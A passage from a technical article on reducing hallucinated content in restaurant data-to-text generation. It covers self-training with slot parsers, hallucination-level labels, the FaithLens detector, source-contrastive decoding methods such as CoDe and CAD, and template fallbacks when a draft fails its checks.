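5. Train a new generator on the original and new pairs together.

To get varied sentences, they added random noise to the decoder's state at each word. The variance at word *i* was $\sigma_0^2/i$, so the noise faded as the sentence went on. This produced over 10,000 sentences that mentioned Burger King.

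A sentence with hallucinated slots becomes a correct example when it is paired with the slots it states. One MR described a highly rated Italian restaurant called The Cambridge Blue. A sample generated from it left out the food and the rating and placed the restaurant near The Bakers, which was not in the MR. That sentence is correct for an MR that includes the landmark but has no food or rating slot.

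The table gives the number of attribute errors on the E2E test set, first with greedy decoding and then with beam search. The rule-based parser uses handwritten patterns, while the learned parser is a set of classifiers trained on the original, noisy data.

| Generator | Parser | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With placeholders | Rule-based | 115 / 83 | 0 / 0 |
| With placeholders | Learned | 115 / 83 | 19 / 3 |
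| Without placeholders | Rule-based | 333 / 341 | 127 / 121 |

For comparison, the challenge winner made 67 errors. The generator without placeholders learned to write names and landmarks correctly, but with greedy decoding its errors on food rose from 14 to 125. Kedzie and McKeown attribute the increase to unstable training.

The same rule-based parser selected the new training data and counted the errors, so the zeros warrant the same caution as Elder and colleagues' perfect score. The paper also gives no separate count of additions. Two students compared 100 outputs with the challenge winner's and rated none of them less correct, which offers some reassurance.

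The wording became a little less like the references. With placeholders and greedy decoding, BLEU fell from 66.9 to 65.6 for the rule-based parser and to 63.8 for the learned one. The texts selected by the rules also led to outputs with more sentences, often with one sentence for a single attribute, such as "It is a family-friendly venue."

Fillippova's method keeps the noisy texts but labels them by their degree of hallucination, so that the user can ask for the cleanest level. Besides the comparison of two language models, she tried a simpler score, the share of words in the text that do not occur in the input:

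$$hal_{WO}(x,y)=1-\frac{|W_y\cap W_x|}{|W_y|}$$

$W_x$ and $W_y$ are the sets of words in the input and the text. This overlap score penalises reasonable inferences. One biography called Ozren Nedoklan a "footballer and manager", which follows from his clubs and his years as a manager, but his information box had no occupation field. The overlap score was therefore high, while the score from the two language models was zero.

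The overlap labels still gave the larger share of fully faithful sentences. However, those sentences were shorter and covered 4.3 table cells on average instead of 4.5, so part of the advantage may come from writing less. If sentences that raters judged "mostly faithful" are also counted, the two methods are almost level, at 82% and 80%, compared with 67% without labels. Tian and colleagues' generator scored 92% on this looser measure but covered only 4.1 cells.

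For a restaurant generator, a slot-matching script could create the label by counting the added slots in each training text. When generating text, the developer would always request zero added slots. Like self-training, this makes additions less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Recent detectors and decoding methods

A slot-matching script can't detect an invented remark about the service, so a system also needs a check that works on any statement. *FaithLens* (December 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that decides whether a document supports a claim and explains its decision. Si and colleagues trained it on 28,000 examples with explanations written by a larger model. They then rewarded it for correct decisions and for explanations that led an untrained model to the right decision.

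The tests used 12 sets of claims from tasks such as summarisation and question answering. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and hallucinated claims, so a detector can't score well by approving every claim.

| Detector | Average macro-F1 | Cost of 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | $1.20 |
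| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| MiniCheck, an earlier specialised detector | 80.7 | – |

The lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to matter, and newer general models have since appeared. The difference in cost is more important for a system that has to check every sentence. The explanations could also help with a second attempt, since they identify the unsupported detail. But none of the 12 tests used lists of slots. To apply the detector to an MR, a program would first have to turn the slots into simple sentences, as Dušek and Kasner did. The developer would then have to measure the detector's accuracy again. Even the newest general models sometimes disagreed with human graders in Kochelka and colleagues' tests.

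Some recent decoding methods compare the model's predictions with and without the source. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, developed one called CoDe for chatbots that answer from a supplied passage. If $p(w\mid x)$ is a word's probability with the source and $p(w)$ its probability without, the combined probability is

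$$p_\alpha(w)\;\propto\;p(w\mid x)^{\alpha}\,p(w)^{1-\alpha}$$

CoDe blends the two predictions by keeping α between 0 and 1. It gives the source more weight when the predictions disagree or when the model is more confident with the source than without it. A second step reranks the most likely words, favouring those that resemble words in the source or attend strongly to them.

Context-aware decoding (CAD), a method from 2024, in effect sets α above 1, which exaggerates the difference the source makes. The value of α can determine whether a slot is hallucinated. Suppose "cheap" has a probability of 0.45 with Cotto's MR and 0.50 without it, and "coffee" has 0.27 with it and 0.05 without. Given the MR, "cheap" is 1.7 times as likely as "coffee". With α = 0.75 it becomes 2.6 times as likely, but with α = 1.5 it becomes 0.7 times as likely, so greedy decoding would correctly choose "coffee".

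On FaithDial, a set of conversations based on supplied passages, a judge model rated 86.9% of Llama 2 7B's replies faithful with greedy decoding, 90.4% with CAD and 90.8% with CoDe. Gains were smaller for stronger models. CoDe raised the figure from 92.2% to 94.0% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.9% to 92.6% with Qwen 2.5 14B.

CoDe's gain in faithfulness comes from its reranking step. When Yang and colleagues removed that step, Llama 2's faithfulness score fell to 85.5%, below that of greedy decoding, but it stayed at 90.8% when they removed the predictions made without the source. Those predictions are meant to make replies more varied and natural, which is useful in conversation but less so when the text must not fill in a missing price range. All these methods also need the model's probabilities for each word, which many hosted services don't fully provide, whereas a separate detector needs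 only the text.

### What to do when a draft fails

A check is only useful if the system has something else to output. Facebook's production system replaced a failed sentence with a template. A fuller procedure could look like this:

```
if the database returned an error or no usable record:
    return a fixed message

repeat at most twice
    draft = constrained_generator(MR)
    if slot_check(draft, MR) and meaning_check(draft, MR):
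        return draft

if a template covers the MR:
    return the template, filled from the MR
return a fixed message
```

The slot check tests for added slots, missing slots and slots with wrong values. The meaning check can be a detector such as FaithLens, which may also catch swapped names and statements outside the slot list. The draft must pass both checks because they miss different errors. Requiring both causes more false alarms, but these do little harm if the template is good.

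Greedy decoding would normally repeat the rejected sentence on the second attempt, so to get a different one the program has to sample, mask the words that caused the failure, or tell the model which detail was unsupported. Masking is the safest if the check can identify those words, although the model may still state the same attribute in other words.

The limit on attempts can substantially affect how many hallucinations reach the output. Suppose the check catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly rejects 5% of faithful drafts. For an easy MR, where 5% of drafts contain a hallucination, only about 0.6% of accepted drafts are wrong. For an unusual MR, 90% of drafts might contain one. Each attempt then has a 9.5% chance of producing a faithful draft that passes and a 9% chance of producing a hallucination that passes, so almost half of the accepted drafts are wrong. If the system uses a correct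 template after one failure, 9% of its outputs for that MR are wrong. If it makes up to three attempts before using the template, 22% are wrong. Repeated failure suggests that the generator can't handle the input, so more attempts mainly give bad drafts more chances to pass.

This calculation also assumes that the check's mistakes are independent. If the script has no pattern for "easy on the wallet", that phrase will pass every time, so people still need to review a sample of accepted drafts.

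As with placeholders, the template has to fit the slots in the current MR. If the user asked about the price and the MR doesn't include it, the output should be something like "I don't have price information for Cotto," not a fluent description of everything else.

The program should decide when to decline, rather than the model, at least where the database response is enough to make that decision. The small models in Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues' tests sometimes invented results even when explicitly told not to. A program that detects an empty result can return a fixed message without calling the model.
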